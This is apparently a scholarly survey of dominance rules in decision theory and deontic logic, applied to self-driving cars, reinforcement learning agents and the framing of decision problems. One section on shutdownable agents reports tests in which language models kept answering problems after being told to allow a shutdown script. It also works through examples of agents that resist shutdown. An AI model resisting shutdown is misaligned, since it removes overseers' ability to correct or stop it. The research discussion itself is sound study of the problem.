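Bentzen connects the formal theory to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom trust arises only when the possible damage may exceed the advantage sought. The button case meets this condition because, compared with neither pushing, Whiff would gain 4 by pushing if Poof also pushes but lose 6 if Poof does not. Luhmann also thought that a lack of trust narrows the range of rational action.

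But Bentzen's levels make no difference to Whiff and Poof, because neither has a dominated act to delete. The same is true of Bentzen's example of two friends deciding whether to go to town. Whiff can conclude that he should push only if he trusts Poof to do his part in the best joint plan, which requires much more trust than expecting him to avoid a dominated act. Bentzen suggests extending the theory to trust in groups, using Horty's account of what a group ought to do. This would give the right answer here, but Bentzen notes that it would not help if both refraining were as good as both pushing.

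### Team reasons

Hayward's own proposal starts from what game theorists call team reasoning, in which a person asks "What should we do?" before asking what her part is. Each agent has a team reason to play her part in the best outcome that the moral, rational agents can bring about together. Whiff and Poof therefore have team reasons to push, and Henry and his friends have team reasons to pursue reform.

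The same difficulty then arises in deciding whether to follow team reasons, because following them is best only if enough others do too. If everyone waits until they can predict that the others will follow them, nobody has a basis for the prediction. Regan's theory partly avoids this because its first step is an unconditional readiness to co-operate, which others can in principle detect. But what a co-operator does still depends on which other co-operators she has identified, so the theory doesn't help people who can't detect each other's readiness.

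Hayward concludes that utilitarians have two kinds of reason, and that neither takes priority. Team reasons lead to the best outcome when enough people follow them, and act-utilitarian reasons are best for responding to what others will predictably do. When these conflict, there may be no single answer to what an agent ought to do. He suggests removing the conflict by becoming people who co-operate by default, through habits such as the solidarity of trade unionists. If Whiff can rely on Poof to push, he has both kinds of reason to push.

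This is a sensible policy for a community whose members face such problems repeatedly, because each person's reliability gives the others a reason to do their part. In a single case, however, a default co-operator in Whiff's position may push even when the evidence shows that Poof won't, and so achieve 0 instead of 6, where Regan's theory would require Whiff to refrain. Hayward accepts that following principles like default co-operation will sometimes lead to predictably worse results.

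## Dominance rules in artificial agents

People learn to co-operate slowly and unreliably, but an engineer can build a decision rule into a machine and write a program that works out what the machine ought to do under that rule. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas have done this with Horty's theory, first for self-driving cars and later for agents that learn from rewards.

### Driving rules in Horty's logic

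Engineers usually specify a machine's behaviour in a temporal logic, which can express claims like "the car will never collide". If they use the same logic for obligations and treat whatever is obligatory as necessary, then the car always does what it ought to do, because whatever is necessary is true. Horty's logic avoids this conclusion by treating obligation separately from necessity.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, used it to restate four of the six rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division for preventing traffic accidents. They considered the other two rules, about limited visibility and avoiding accidents when possible, too vague to formalise. The table shows the four rules as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas revised them in 2021.

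| Mobileye's rule | Version in Horty's logic |
|---|---|
| Do not hit someone from behind | The car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead |
| Do not cut in recklessly | The car ought to see to it that whenever it cuts in, it does so without being reckless |
| Right of way is given, not taken | Each car ought to see to it that it never proceeds without the right of way, and the cars as a group ought to see to it that one of them has it |
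| You need not wait forever for a perfect gap | A car that wants to change lanes may refrain from waiting until it has the right of way |

The first rule also has a weaker version, on which the car ought to *refrain* from hitting the car ahead, meaning that it must not choose an act that guarantees a collision when a collision is avoidable. The weaker version is useful because, on Horty's definition, a car has an obligation only if its optimal acts guarantee the result. Hardly any act can guarantee that there will be no collision over a long stretch of driving, so the car would rarely have the obligation in the table. But even an act that makes a collision almost certain satisfies the weaker version.

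The right-of-way rule was harder to formalise. The first version required each car to see to it that either it does not proceed or everyone else gives way to it. A car that is sliding on a wet road and can't stop can't satisfy the first condition, so if it still has the obligation, it ought to see to it that everyone else gives way.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found this unreasonable and changed the wording to "if the car does not have the right of way, it does not proceed". The problem remains, because this is equivalent to "the car has the right of way or it does not proceed". If the sliding car still has this obligation, it ought to see to it that it has the right of way. Horty's theory already gives a better answer. If the car can't make the others give way, none of its acts guarantees either condition, so it no longer has the obligation.

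In the 2020 version, the last rule in the table obliged a car that wanted to change lanes not to wait. The 2021 version makes this a permission, which means only that the car has no obligation to wait. This fits Mobileye's wording better, since a car that doesn't have to wait may still choose to.

The formal version also showed that Mobileye's proposal has the unwelcome consequence of allowing a car to bring about accidents between other cars. The proposal makes a car responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. But a car that keeps braking can make the car behind it brake too, so that a third car hits the second. The proposal permits the first car to refrain from refraining from bringing this about, and in Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it.

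Rules that ignore accidents between others leave a car free to contribute to them, so the logic is hardly needed to reach this conclusion. The formal result also covers only acts that guarantee an accident. Repeated braking rarely does, because the other drivers might react in time. If a crash that was not guaranteed happens anyway, the car has not seen to it on Horty's definition, just as McNamara's shooter had not seen to the injury.

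Another difficulty is that an agent can lose an obligation by neglecting it. Suppose someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today. It seems she ought to go tomorrow, but this doesn't follow in Horty's theory, because tomorrow's obligations depend only on which acts are best tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the obligation carries over if what she did today was optimal. But in that case, today's act already guaranteed that she would go tomorrow, so she keeps the obligation only when she can't fail to meet it.

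### Checking a controller

Designers often describe a controller as an automaton, which has a finite number of states and moves between them as the car acts. Each move has a weight, and some rule combines the weights along a run into a single value. For example, if the weights are times to collision, the smallest weight on a run measures its closest call. The 2021 program checks whether a car has a given obligation in two stages:

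1. For each act the car could take first, find the best and worst values of the runs that start with it. Reject an act if its best value is below another act's worst value.
2. For each remaining act, test whether the required result holds on every run that starts with it. The car has the obligation if every remaining act passes.

The first stage is a form of interval dominance. When a single agent acts in an unpredictable environment, it gives the same results as Horty's theory, apart from some ties. When other agents are also choosing, it can miss cases of dominance. For instance, it would keep both the express and the local bus as options for Ana because their ranges of values overlap, even though the express is better whichever road Ben takes.

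Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the program to a 2004 controller for entering and leaving a highway. If every car uses this controller, there are no collisions, but their model also includes other cars that drive recklessly. With those cars included, the program found that a car using the controller has no obligation to avoid collisions unless it has already given up on entering the highway. It doesn't even have an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step, because another driver might hit it whatever it does. This is an example of McNamara's objection that dominance yields too few obligations, and the missing obligation is the most important one for a self-driving car.

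They then changed the model so that a collision can occur only if the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive. With a large weight on yielding, yielding is the only optimal act, so the car ought to see to it that there is no collision at the next step. With different weights, refusing to yield is also optimal, so the car loses this obligation and gains permission to drive aggressively. In another version, an ambulance loses its permission to leave the highway early when the weights favour courteous driving.

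The weights determine what the car ought to do. The program shows designers which obligations follow from the weights they choose, but not whether the car will meet them.

### From dominance to expected value

Researchers usually model agents that learn from rewards with a Markov decision process, which has four main parts:

- A set of situations the agent can be in. These are usually called states, but unlike the states in a decision table, they can depend on what the agent does.
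- The actions available in each situation.
- The probability $T(s,a,s')$ of moving to situation $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$.
- The reward $R(s)$ for entering each situation.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every situation. Its value from a starting situation $s$ is the expected total reward,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every situation.

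We can unroll such a process into one of Horty's trees. The starting situation becomes the first moment, and each situation that could come next becomes a later moment. A return to an earlier situation counts as a new moment. An act is again a set of histories, and the value of a history is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

The tree now includes probabilities, so acts can be compared by expected value. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call this theory expected act utilitarianism. They define the quality of an act $K$ by assuming that the agent will choose the best act at each later moment:

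$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} P(m' \mid K)\, \max_{K'} Q(K')$$

Here $m'$ is a moment that might come next and $K'$ is an act available at that moment.

Suppose a drone can fly south, which is worth 7.5 on average, or north to a junction. At the junction it can pass through a checkpoint, which is worth 7, or take a gamble that averages 6.8. Flying north has a quality of 7, the value of the better option at the junction, so the drone ought to fly south. If the checkpoint were worth 10, the drone ought to fly north.

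Flying north would still not guarantee that the drone passes the checkpoint, because it could choose the gamble at the junction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add strategic obligations, which depend on a whole policy. The optimal policy is to fly north and then pass the checkpoint, so the drone has a strategic obligation to pass it. An agent has a strategic obligation to bring about a result if following every optimal policy makes that result true, so an agent that acts optimally meets all its strategic obligations.

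This theory avoids two problems with dominance. First, it can take chance into account. If a random rockfall is equally likely to delay either bus, the express has the higher expected value, even though the two sets of possible outcomes are incomparable. Second, an obligation can include a probability. A drone in high wind can't guarantee that it will stay away from a playground, but it may be able to guarantee a 75% chance of doing so.

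Obligations under the theory are also practical to check. A program finds an optimal policy, deletes every action the policy doesn't use, and tests whether the required result holds in the remaining model. In one experiment, the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The model had 50,000 situations and more than 3 million transitions, and the program checked each obligation in less than half a minute.

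But since obligations come from the reward, a badly chosen reward leads to bad obligations. In the paper's main example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital, and its reward favours a short route that passes over a children's playground. Under the theory, the drone therefore has no obligation to avoid the playground, and designers who want it to have one must impose it separately. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did this by adjusting the optimal policy until the drone had about a 75% chance of avoiding the playground, which reduced its expected utility from 142 to almost 120.

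Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to reconcile this with Horty's approach by supposing two rewards, an explicit one that describes the agent's mission and an implicit one that describes the norms it must respect. The agent should choose the policy that is best for the mission among those that are best according to the norms.

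However, nobody writes down the second reward, and it may be impossible to express as a reward for entering individual situations. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that we might then need a logical formula to specify which histories are best. That formula seems to make the second reward unnecessary. Horty derives obligations from the values of histories, but here the designers choose the obligations directly, and the values seem to play no part in determining them.

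### Improving a policy under a constraint

A typical constraint is that the agent must reach a goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85. Makarova and Abbas start with a policy that satisfies the constraint and then try to improve it, one situation at a time:

1. Calculate the probability of success from each situation under the current policy.
2. For each action available in the situation under review, calculate the probability of success if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy.
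3. Discard the actions for which this probability is below the threshold.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value, if it improves on the current one.

The method stops when a full pass through the situations produces no changes. There are finitely many policies, and each change increases the policy's value, so no policy can recur. Makarova and Abbas conclude that the method always ends at a local optimum, where no change in a single situation would increase the value without violating the constraint, although changes in several situations at once might.

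The proof has a gap, because step 3 checks the threshold from the situation under review, while the constraint applies from the start. Suppose an agent must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.5. Its first move has a 50% chance of taking it to a junction, and otherwise it fails. At the junction, its current plan is certain to reach the goal, while another action is more rewarding but reaches the goal only half the time. That action passes step 3, but adopting it reduces the overall probability of success to 0.25. The method could avoid this by recalculating the probability from the start before accepting a change.

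Makarova and Abbas tested the method on two processes small enough that they could find the best policy by trying every policy. In the first, which has four situations, the agent had to reach one of them with a probability of at least 0.4. The method increased the value from 69.98 to 71.05, which is the best possible.

In the second process, a robot moved between six squares and had to reach one of them with a probability of at least 0.3. The method increased the value from 14.64 to 26.03 and then stopped, although the best policy has a value of 78.71. The initial policy was one change away from the best one, but the method first changed the action in a different square. It then needed two changes at once to reach the best policy.

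The method is less likely to get stuck if it sometimes picks an allowed action at random, even when this makes the policy worse. In one run, it accepted a change that lowered the value from 149.71 to 149.53, and then reached the best possible value, 168.42. Too much randomness prevents the policy from settling. When the robot also had to avoid a hazard, choosing at random 40% of the time worked best, but the method still found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, a low success rate for a problem with six squares.

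This approach represents other agents only as part of the environment's randomness. The obligation to make sure that some car has the right of way belongs to the cars as a group, so a model with only one agent can't express it. The approach also doesn't compare options separately for each choice that another agent might make.

The fixed probabilities also do not account for people adapting to the agent. If drivers learn that a self-driving car always yields, some will stop yielding to it, and the designers' estimates will be wrong. Two agents designed this way could repeat the mistake in the button case, where each treated the other's choice as a coin toss although both reasoned the same way.

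### Agents that do not resist shutdown

Designers could also use a dominance rule to limit the damage if they give an agent the wrong goals. An agent can often achieve more of almost any goal by running for longer, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes after the same number of time steps.

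For example, such an agent might prefer making five paperclips to making four if it would be shut down after the second step either way. But it would have no preference between either of these outcomes and any outcome in which it runs for three steps. Outcomes of different lengths are incomparable rather than tied, so adding a paperclip to one of them wouldn't create a preference. When the agent has no preference between two options, it chooses between them at random.

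Thornley argues that this does not imply the agent would resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent never treats any length as strictly impossible. It might be shut down early even if it resists, and it might be left running even if it doesn't. So it chooses between gambles that assign different probabilities to the same lengths.

For these choices, Thornley derives a rule called Neutrality, which closely resembles a condition from earlier work called timestep dominance. Under this rule, the agent chooses one gamble over another if they cover the same lengths and

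- for every length, given that length, the first is at least as good as the second, and
- for at least one length, given that length, it prefers the first.

In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but increases its chance of running for two steps, instead of one, from 10% to 90%.

| | Runs for one step | Runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
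|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Resisting produces more paperclips on average, but allowing shutdown produces one more in each column. The agent therefore allows it.

Thornley has a good defence of the paperclip agent's reasoning, which resembles the student's bad argument for not studying in that the agent's choice affects which column it ends up in. The student prefers studying and passing to not studying and failing, but Thornley points out that the agent has no comparable preference between the columns. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to change their probabilities.

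Thornley derives the rule from the principle that you should not pay to make one outcome more likely than another when you have no preference between them. Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours. Bribing the server to make one of them more likely would be strange. Likewise, an agent with no preference between different lengths should not pay to make one more likely. The principle also implies that you must take the box with the extra dollar in Hare's puzzle, so people who think you may take either box have a reason to doubt the principle.

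Since resisting shutdown nearly always uses time or other resources, Thornley concludes that these agents would almost never do it. One exception is that an agent might resist by accident, for example if the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button. An agent might also resist if it would treat its own survival as evidence that it is powerful. Suppose it would expect to make 10 paperclips in the second step if it resisted and survived. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips for the shorter length and 10 for the longer, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3. Neither option is better for both lengths, so the rule permits the agent to resist.

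Thornley expects any such resistance to be feeble, because surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of the agent's power. If the agent would expect 11 paperclips after surviving that way, feeble resistance dominates serious resistance. In Thornley's example, feeble resistance increases the chance of running for two steps from 10% to only 10.01%. This is reassuring if agents interpret their survival as Thornley expects, but that would be hard to confirm in advance.

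### Ignoring how likely each length is

Neutrality alone gives an agent little guidance, because most choices are not so one-sided. Suppose an agent can follow one of two plans, Exploit or Invest. Exploit earns the user $1 in the first step and nothing in the second, while Invest earns nothing in the first step and $3 in the second. The agent has a 1% chance of being shut down after the first step.

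| | Runs for one step | Runs for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 |

Exploit is better if the agent runs for one step and Invest is better if it runs for two, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley (last revised July 2026) therefore proves a stronger result. Under some further assumptions, the agent calculates each plan's expected utility for each possible run length, adds the results without weighting them by how likely each length is, and picks the plan with the highest total. If a dollar has the same utility for both lengths, Exploit totals 2 and Invest totals 3, so the agent invests.

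It may seem surprising that an agent with no preference between lengths can weigh a loss for one length against a gain for another. The exchange rate comes from its training. Suppose its designers have trained it to be indifferent, when the two lengths are equally likely, between adding a dollar to what it earns for one length and adding a dollar to what it earns for the other. Let (*x*, *y*) be a plan that earns *x* if the agent runs for one step and *y* if it runs for two. A short argument then shows that the agent prefers Invest to Exploit:

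1. Invest, which is (0, 3), is better than (0, 2.5) with equally likely lengths. This follows from Neutrality, which applies even when two gambles give the lengths different probabilities.
2. When the lengths are equally likely, (0, 2.5) is exactly as good as (1, 1.5), because of the training.
3. By Neutrality again, (1, 1.5) with equally likely lengths is better than Exploit, which is (1, 1).

The same argument leads the agent to invest even when the chance of an early shutdown is 99%, although Invest then earns only 3 cents on average, compared with $1 for Exploit. Its designers could prevent this by making a dollar count for less if the agent runs for two steps. But they have to decide how much less during training, before they know how likely an early shutdown will be in each situation.

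The stronger result also makes it harder to dismiss the agent that takes survival as evidence of power. If a paperclip has the same utility for both lengths, resisting shutdown totals 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing it totals 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent prefers to resist and is not merely permitted to. This makes Thornley's argument that its resistance would be feeble much more important.

### What the proposal costs, and whether it is needed

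Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares agents of this kind to someone who argues against paying taxes on the grounds that they will either go to jail for nonpayment or not, and in both cases would be better off not having paid. The argument is bad because paying makes jail less likely.

Thorstad is mainly concerned with the results of training agents this way. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, did so in 2026 in simple grid worlds. In these worlds, an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that extends the game. The training rewards an agent for choosing short and long games equally often, and for collecting as many coins as it can in whichever game it chooses. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

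In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it if the longer game offers more coins. An agent trained with Cullen and colleagues' method presses it only half the time, no matter how many more coins the longer game offers. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax.

The comparison with the tax dodger doesn't show that the agent reasons badly, because the agent has no preference between game lengths, whereas a taxpayer prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. But the agent's user may well prefer one length to another. If the longer game offers a thousand coins and the shorter game offers one, the user wants the agent to press the button. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness, which compares each game only with others of the same length, differs from the ordinary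 idea of being useful.

The drawback is probably smaller outside grid worlds, because the agent can still make long-term investments, as in Thornley's example. It would matter most where an agent has to keep running to do its job. For instance, if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a delivery robot would not spend time recharging just to stay on.

Thorstad also questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify accepting this drawback, partly because of how language models have behaved in tests. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems, and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply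 with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

When researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, the models stopped resisting. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests involved a task where continuing would cause serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about how more capable agents would behave when more is at stake.

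Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that people expect something bad to happen if the agent continues. An agent that cares about what people want therefore has a reason to stop, even without special preferences about length. This is a good reason to expect well-meaning agents to comply. But Thornley's proposal is also meant to work for an agent that cares only about paperclips, which would not treat the request as a reason to stop. So whether the safety tax is worth accepting depends largely on how likely developers are to create an agent like that by mistake.

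## What a problem description must settle before a rule gives an answer

Before applying a dominance rule, a person has to list the states, acts and outcomes, and a program's designers have to do the same for the program. Two people can describe the same situation with different lists, and the same rule may then give them different answers.

### Splitting a state

Ana is choosing between the train (4, 4, 4), the motorbike (12, 0, 3) and the van (9, 2, 2) for next month's delivery. The numbers give the value of each act if the road is dry, snowy or flooded, in that order. She weights the three states equally, so she books the motorbike. Suppose she now lists snow before midnight and snow after midnight as separate states, although the hour makes no difference to the value of any act.

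| | Dry | Early snow | Late snow | Flood | Average before split | Average after split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: train | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *b*: motorbike | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| *c*: van | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.33 | 3.75 |

Equal weighting now selects the train, though nothing about the road has changed. Ana could also make it select the van by dividing the dry state into three states and the snowy one into six. The averages would then be 4 for the train, 3.9 for the motorbike and 4.1 for the van.

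Denœux gives an example of an investor who weights three economic scenarios equally. If she splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, she should buy a different stock. If she then learns that there is no life on Mars, she deletes one of the duplicates and should buy the original stock again.

Such splits don't affect maximin, minimax regret or dominance, because a copied column adds no new worst outcome, no larger regret and no new comparison between acts.

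If Ana knows nothing about the weather, having two names for snow gives her no reason to take snow more seriously. Arrow and Hurwicz made this a requirement in the duplication condition, which underlies the extremes order. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, considers it the condition that best captures complete ignorance.

Maskin uses a different condition that also looks harmless. He requires that adding a state in which all the acts are equally good should make no difference. He shows that equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with strict dominance, symmetry and some more technical conditions. So an agent has to decide which kind of extra column she most wants to ignore.

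Gustafsson's proof that every plausible rule depends on how the states are divided concerns an agent who considers no state more probable than any other:

1. With two states, the acts (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good, because they differ only in which state has which outcome.
2. If splitting makes no difference, we can split the second state, and (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are equally good.
3. The acts (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) differ only by a swap of the first and third states, so they are also equally good.
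4. By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1). But (2, 2, 1) dominates it.

The proof also assumes that adding a third act doesn't change how the first two compare. Equal weighting avoids the contradiction because step 2 fails under it. Under maximin and Hurwicz's rule, the conclusion holds, and the dominated act is as good as the act that dominates it. The same is true under minimax regret, which also lets additional acts affect the comparison.

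An agent who relies on dominance alone can reject step 1, because she regards (2, 1) and (1, 2) as incomparable. Gustafsson sees no rational basis for this, since each act's advantage exactly matches the other's. That is convincing if the states are the two sides of a fair coin, but less so if the agent merely has no evidence about the states, because then she also has no evidence that the advantages match.

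Equal weighting would be less arbitrary if there were a correct way to divide the states. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct if some possible act would have different outcomes in them. He includes all possible acts, not just the available ones, because otherwise a new option could change the number of states and so reverse the ranking of the existing options. But he admits that this would probably produce a huge number of states. For example, early and late snow would be distinct states because someone could offer Ana a bet on whether snow falls before midnight, even if nobody ever does.

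### States missing from the list

Splitting a state is harmless for dominance, but omitting one may not be. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that it might eat native plants instead. Suppose that releasing it costs nothing, and that the outcomes have these values:

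| | Moth eats the cactus | Moth dies out | Not listed: moth eats native plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 10 | 0 | −50 |
| Do not release it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the moth dominates if we look only at the first two columns, but not if we include the third. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, and it eradicated the cactus, but other releases of this kind ended badly.

An omitted state can't make the dominated act dominant, because releasing the moth is still better in the first column. At most, it can make the two acts incomparable. The effect on maximin may be worse, because an omitted state can reverse the choice. Ana books the train under maximin because its worst outcome is 4. If she has overlooked the possibility of a rail strike on a dry day, which would make the train worth 1, then the train's worst outcome is below the van's, and under maximin she should have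 booked the van.

How much is dominance worth if the list may be incomplete? In Ana's original problem, the bus was worth 6 and the post 2, whichever road Ben took. Suppose the worst thing she has overlooked is that an overheated bus could spoil the medicine, making the bus 96 worse than the post. If ε is the probability that something unlisted happens, the bus still has the higher expected utility when

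$$4(1-\varepsilon) > 96\,\varepsilon$$

which means that ε must be below 4%. So Ana needs at least a rough upper limit on a probability, which dominance reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary. If the bus were better in only one column and equal in the other, she would also need a lower limit on the probability of that column.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways in which a list can grow. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat at first considers only whether her rent will rise. She then realises that her landlord might sell, which adds a column. When she hears that interest rates might rise, she has to split the existing columns, because the cost of buying depends on the rate. The second kind of omission is easy to miss, since the original columns may have seemed to cover everything.

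### A column for "something else"

One remedy is to add a column for everything the agent hasn't thought of, but its cells are hard to fill in. If Ana enters every value that might occur for both the bus and the post, the every-member order can't compare the two cells, so the bus no longer dominates. The extremes order treats the cells as equally good, so the bus wins on the other columns. Treating them as equally good is reasonable only if surprises could be as good or as bad for one act as for the other.

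The column is also hard to assign a probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", and several later writers have agreed. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this is no reason to reject such catch-all possibilities. Her example is someone with a wrapped book who thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. De Canson thinks that when this person learns about short stories, they distinguish a more specific possibility within one they had already left open.

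Steele and Stefánsson worry instead that nobody can grasp "all the other ways the world might be". They also point out that people who don't suspect they have overlooked anything do not reason with such a column. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest column, which stands for the possibilities an agent suspects she has left out.

The modest version seems good enough for decisions. People can learn which situations tend to surprise them, and Steele and Stefánsson mention new technologies as an obvious case. A courier who has made thousands of deliveries has some evidence about how often something unforeseen goes wrong. She may not be able to give an exact rate, but she can often say whether it is below 4%.

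Steele and Stefánsson apply the idea to cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer spraying in every event she can list and still decide against it. Suppose, for illustration, that spraying is better by 5 units of utility in each listed event, but she gives "something else" a probability of 10% and expects spraying to be worse by 60 in that case. The expected difference is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5, so she maximizes expected utility by not spraying. Someone who saw only the listed events would think she had chosen a dominated act.

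The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for how an agent should change her probabilities when she discovers a new possibility. She keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities she already had in mind. Suppose Ana gives the valley road a probability of 0.7 and the hill road 0.3, then realises that Ben might stay at home and gives that 0.2. Under the rule, the other two probabilities fall to 0.56 and 0.24. If waiting is worth 0 when Ben stays at home, its expected utility falls from 7 to 5.6, so she should take the bus, which is worth 6.

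Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, as do several other philosophers. It could fail if, for example, Ana gave the two roads equal probabilities only because she knew of two roads, and then learned that there are two hill roads. She may well then decide that Ben is twice as likely to take a hill road as the valley road. This is the problem of splitting states again, except that here the split gives her new information.

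Other economists have modelled agents who expect to discover new possibilities. According to Steele and Stefánsson, John Quiggin proved that, in his framework, becoming aware of more possibilities is worth more to a more risk-averse agent. These models can't identify what an agent has overlooked, but they can help her decide how much to spend on looking, or whether to choose an act she can reverse later.

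### Single acts and whole plans

An agent can list every state and still get different verdicts depending on what she counts as an act. *Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) discusses a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Accepting and writing the review is worth 3, declining is worth 2, and accepting but never writing it is worth 1. If he accepted, he would never write it.

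Should he accept? Jackson and Pargetter distinguish two answers:

- Actualism values an option by what would in fact happen if the agent chose it, including what he would do later. Accepting is worth 1 and declining is worth 2, so he should decline.
- Possibilism considers only what the agent could do. Accepting is worth 3 because he could write the review, so he should accept.

Actualism seems to excuse the professor from a task because he is lazy, while possibilism seems to leave the editor without a review. On both views, he ought to write the review once he has accepted, so they differ only on whether he should accept.

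The actualist's verdict also depends on which alternatives count. Many consequentialists compare only fully specific acts, such as "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline". Gustafsson defends an older view, which he traces to Jeremy Bentham, on which we compare each act only with not doing it. Whether the difference matters depends on whether the professor can settle now that he will write later.

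| Can he settle now whether he will write? | Comparing fully specific acts | Comparing each act with not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| No | He ought to decline | He ought to decline |
| Yes | He ought to accept and write | He ought to decline, and he ought to accept and write |

The last cell contains two obligations that the professor can't meet together. Gustafsson replies that the professor can still avoid doing anything wrong. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he does accept and write it, that reason no longer holds, so he has no obligation to decline.

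Jacob Ross raises a harsher case against this view. A child asks her grandfather for water, and he is about to give her arsenic by mistake. Drain cleaner would injure her but not kill her, and if he doesn't give her that, he will give her the arsenic. Giving her drain cleaner is therefore better than not giving it to her, so it follows that he ought to do it. By the same reasoning, he ought to give her bleach, and he ought to give her ammonia. Gustafsson answers that only giving her water avoids all wrongdoing, and he blames actualism for the awful recommendations.

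Gustafsson's positive argument is that an act ought to be done exactly when not doing it is wrong. A theory that compares only fully specific acts can imply that the professor ought to accept and write. But "not both accepting and writing" is not one of those acts, so the theory needs a separate explanation of why that is wrong. Gustafsson's theory is tidier in this respect, but an agent can't safely act on any one of its verdicts until she has checked it against all the others.

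Horty's basic theory gives the professor no answer. Its states are the choices of *other* agents, so the professor's own later choice is not a state. Accepting therefore has the set of values {3, 1}, declining has {2}, and neither dominates. According to McNamara's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Horty's last chapter extends the theory to sequences of acts over time and briefly discusses actualism and possibilism. If the options are the professor's plans, accepting and writing is worth 3, more than either of the other plans, so it is the only undominated one.

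That is the right answer for an agent that will carry out its plan. The drone in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's theory can assume that it will act optimally at later moments if its program makes it do so. The professor has no such program, so if he can't commit himself now, he does better to treat his later choice as a state that he has good evidence about. He might also look for an option missing from the list, such as accepting with a co-author who will make sure the review gets written.

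### Probability spread over sets

Some descriptions give probabilities for sets of states but not for the individual states in them. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, represent this kind of information. They start from a *mass function* m, which distributes a total of 1 over sets of states. The mass of a set is the probability that the evidence shows only that the true state is in that set.

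In an example from Denœux, an investor considers three economic scenarios. Her evidence gives a mass of 0.4 to the first scenario alone, 0.2 to "the first or the second", 0.1 to the third alone, and 0.3 to "any of the three". The belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets of scenarios that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets compatible with it. Her belief in the first scenario is 0.4, and its plausibility is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9.

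Suppose a stock is worth 37, 25 or 23 in the three scenarios. To find its lowest expected utility, we use the worst outcome in each set, which is 23 for two of the sets:

$$(0.1 + 0.3) \times 23 + 0.2 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 37 = 29$$

For the highest, we use the best outcome in each set, which is 37 for all but one:

$$0.1 \times 23 + (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) \times 37 = 35.6$$

So the stock's expected utility lies between 29 and 35.6. Zhou and colleagues would compare such intervals by the extremes order. A second stock in Denœux's example has an interval from 30.2 to 54.8, so it ranks above the first. A third stock's interval runs from 22.3 to 49.3, so it ranks below the second but is incomparable to the first. The investor can therefore choose the second stock without dividing up the masses further.

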